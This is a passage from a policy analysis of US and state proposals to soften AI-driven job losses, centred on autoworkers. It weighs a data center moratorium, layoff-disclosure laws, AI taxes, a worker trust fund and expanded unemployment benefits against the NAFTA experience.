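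Data center companies make a separate case against the moratorium. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Post that it "risks rationing access to digital services, impairs our global competitiveness" and would affect Americans' daily lives. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. The bill's text supports his warning about rationing. The ban would cover a large, liquid-cooled site even if it stored hospital records and ran no AI. If demand for computing kept growing while capacity didn't, prices would rise, and a hospital might have to outbid an AI company for space.

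The argument about competitiveness mainly concerns China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. To address this, Sanders would ban exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would initially cut off even allies such as Germany and Japan. The ban would make it harder for other countries to get ahead during the halt, but China could still use chips it makes or already owns.

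This is a strong objection to stopping construction in one country. It is much weaker against the AFL-CIO's rules, since requiring GM to give workers six months' notice would help China very little. Opponents of regulation often raise the same objection to both.

### Counting the layoffs

The bill with the broadest political support would only require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed it in 2025. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

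New York has already tried something similar. Since 2025, employers filing the advance notice the state requires for large layoffs have had to disclose whether AI is behind them. In the first year, no employer cited AI in these notices. Nationally, the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total. If only 5 percent of those cuts were in New York, that would be about 7,000 jobs.

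Some of those cuts would have been too small to require a notice. But employers also have reasons to give investors and the state different answers. Telling investors that AI is replacing workers may make a company look efficient, while telling the state may attract angry politicians. Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

California's version, SB 951, has a clearer test. It applies when AI or automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law, one of four on AI at work that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds information about AI to the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs, relocations and closures. The state will publish quarterly totals after the law takes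 effect in July 2027. A similar disclosure rule took effect in Connecticut in October 2026.

Michigan would learn little about its car plants by copying these laws. GM could truthfully have blamed weak sales for the March layoffs at Factory Zero, and a company files no notice when it opens a new plant that needs fewer workers from the start.

Another of the California laws, SB 947, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone solely on the basis of an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the decision against other relevant information. For example, if software rated an assembler as too slow, her supervisor would have to find out whether late parts were the cause. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill the year before, so union pressure seems to have had some effect. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both laws because of compliance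 costs and possible penalties.

### Paying for the losses

Several Democrats want AI companies to pay for the disruption. In August 2026 Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care. Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company would pay tax on its AI revenue or on the value of the tokens it sells, whichever is higher. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. A company that sold $1 billion worth of tokens for $800 million would owe tax on $1 billion. The tax rate would rise with unemployment.

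A carmaker might also have to pay the tax. If GM used a freely available model to cut its labor costs, it would owe the tax itself because no AI company would be selling it the service. Somebody would then have to determine whether the model had cut labor costs, which is as hard as determining the cause of a layoff.

Casar also says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage of automating them. Employers pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on wages but none on a robot, so replacing an autoworker who earns $73,000 saves them about $5,600 a year in tax. If the robot's AI software cost $5,000 a year, the tax rate would have to be 112 percent to cancel that advantage. The tax could raise a lot of money, but it would probably save few assembly-line jobs, because the machine is most of the cost of automating them.

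Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September that would create a trust fund for workers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The fund would pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Randi Weingarten and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien both praise the bill in Kelly's collection of endorsements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

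In October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed changing ordinary unemployment insurance instead. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, is a cosponsor.

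### Would any of this have helped under NAFTA?

The people NAFTA hurt had little time to adjust, little compensation and little influence over what happened to them. The proposals deal with these problems very unevenly.

| Proposal | Slows job losses | Pays displaced workers | Gives workers a say first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | Probably, mainly in offices | Only through later laws | Only through later laws | Introduced in both chambers |
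| AFL-CIO's rules for employers | A little | No | Yes, if they include bargaining | Partly law in some states |
| White House framework | No | No | No | Proposed to Congress |
| Warner–Hawley layoff reports | No | No | No | Introduced in both chambers |
| Casar's AI tax | A little | Through public jobs | No | Introduced in the House |
| Kelly's trust fund | A little | Yes | Some role, according to union supporters | Introduced in the Senate |
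| Wyden's unemployment benefits | No | Yes | No | Introduced in the Senate |
| California's layoff notices | No | No | Notice only | Law, in effect from July 2027 |

Hakobyan and McLaren's study of wages under NAFTA and Autor's work on the China shock provide fairly good evidence that slowing a shock helps. But a data center moratorium would slow the wrong part of AI for most autoworkers. Three of the job forecasts in the bill's findings concern white-collar work, including a prediction by Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, that AI will eliminate "literally half of all white-collar jobs in the U.S." A shortage of computing could delay such losses. It would also slow the training of better robots, but carmakers could keep installing the cobots and cameras they already have. The engineers and university members in Fain's union would gain more time than its assemblers.

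Unlike Trade Adjustment Assistance, Wyden's bill wouldn't require workers to show that they lost their jobs because of trade, so a laid-off waitress in a factory town could also claim benefits. The longer benefits would not have helped workers who lost jobs because of NAFTA in the 1990s, because national unemployment fell from about 6 percent in 1994 to 4 percent in 2000, well below the 8.5 percent needed to trigger them. Mass layoffs in one town might not set off a trigger based on state unemployment either, since the 5,000 jobs at Belvidere were less than 0.1 percent of the Illinois labor force.

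Casar's tax has a similar weakness, since its rate depends on unemployment, but it would at least raise some money in good years. Kelly's trust fund may be the best answer to the broken promise of retraining, because it would have its own source of income. Hyman's study supports spending on retraining, though his results suggest that it would replace only part of an autoworker's lost pay. A later Congress could still cut the fund's tax or spend the money on something else.

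The largest gap is workers' lack of a say in automation. A layoff notice comes after the company has bought the machine, and California's rule on automated firing doesn't apply when a company eliminates the job itself. No sponsor of the federal bills advertises a right to bargain before an employer automates. Congress could create one by adding a sentence to the 1935 labor law, at almost no cost to taxpayers. But it would help only workers who have a union, and they still might not get what they ask for.

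Germany offers some evidence that early consultation can work. Employers there must consult elected works councils about planned technology, which may help explain why German factories kept most of their workers when they introduced robots. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Germany also has strong unions and apprenticeships.

The White House framework does worst on this test. Its closest precedent is NAFTA's ban on local-production rules, because a preemption law that covered employment could override California's protections without replacing them.

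### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Two weeks later, a group of current and incoming House members called for a national moratorium outside the Capitol, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. One was Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely decides what the House votes on. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a halt. The idea has gained support since March, when most members of both parties rejected it.

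A moratorium bill still faces a president who wants more data centers and could veto it, which would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override. Bills that don't pass by early January expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hawley has also called for a moratorium and urged fellow Republicans to act before they lose their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). His support makes the idea bipartisan but doesn't bring it close to a two-thirds majority.

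States and towns have moved faster than Congress. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers in July, and Texas later paused new connections to its grid while it carried out an audit. In November, voters backed restrictions in 40 of the 41 local and state ballot measures on data centers.

Most of this opposition, however, is about electricity bills, water and noise rather than jobs. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia, who said Democrats would probably focus on electricity rates, the environment and how officials approve new sites. Trump has said he would have signed a Republican bill on data centers' electricity costs that Senate Democrats blocked as too weak. A compromise on electricity therefore looks more likely than a moratorium. It could satisfy many of the voters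 who want a moratorium but leave autoworkers no better protected.

AI will be a major issue when the UAW decides whom to support in the next presidential election, according to the Miami Herald. But the next president takes office in January 2029, almost nine months after the Detroit contracts expire, so Fain will probably have to bargain over AI before he can get a national law.
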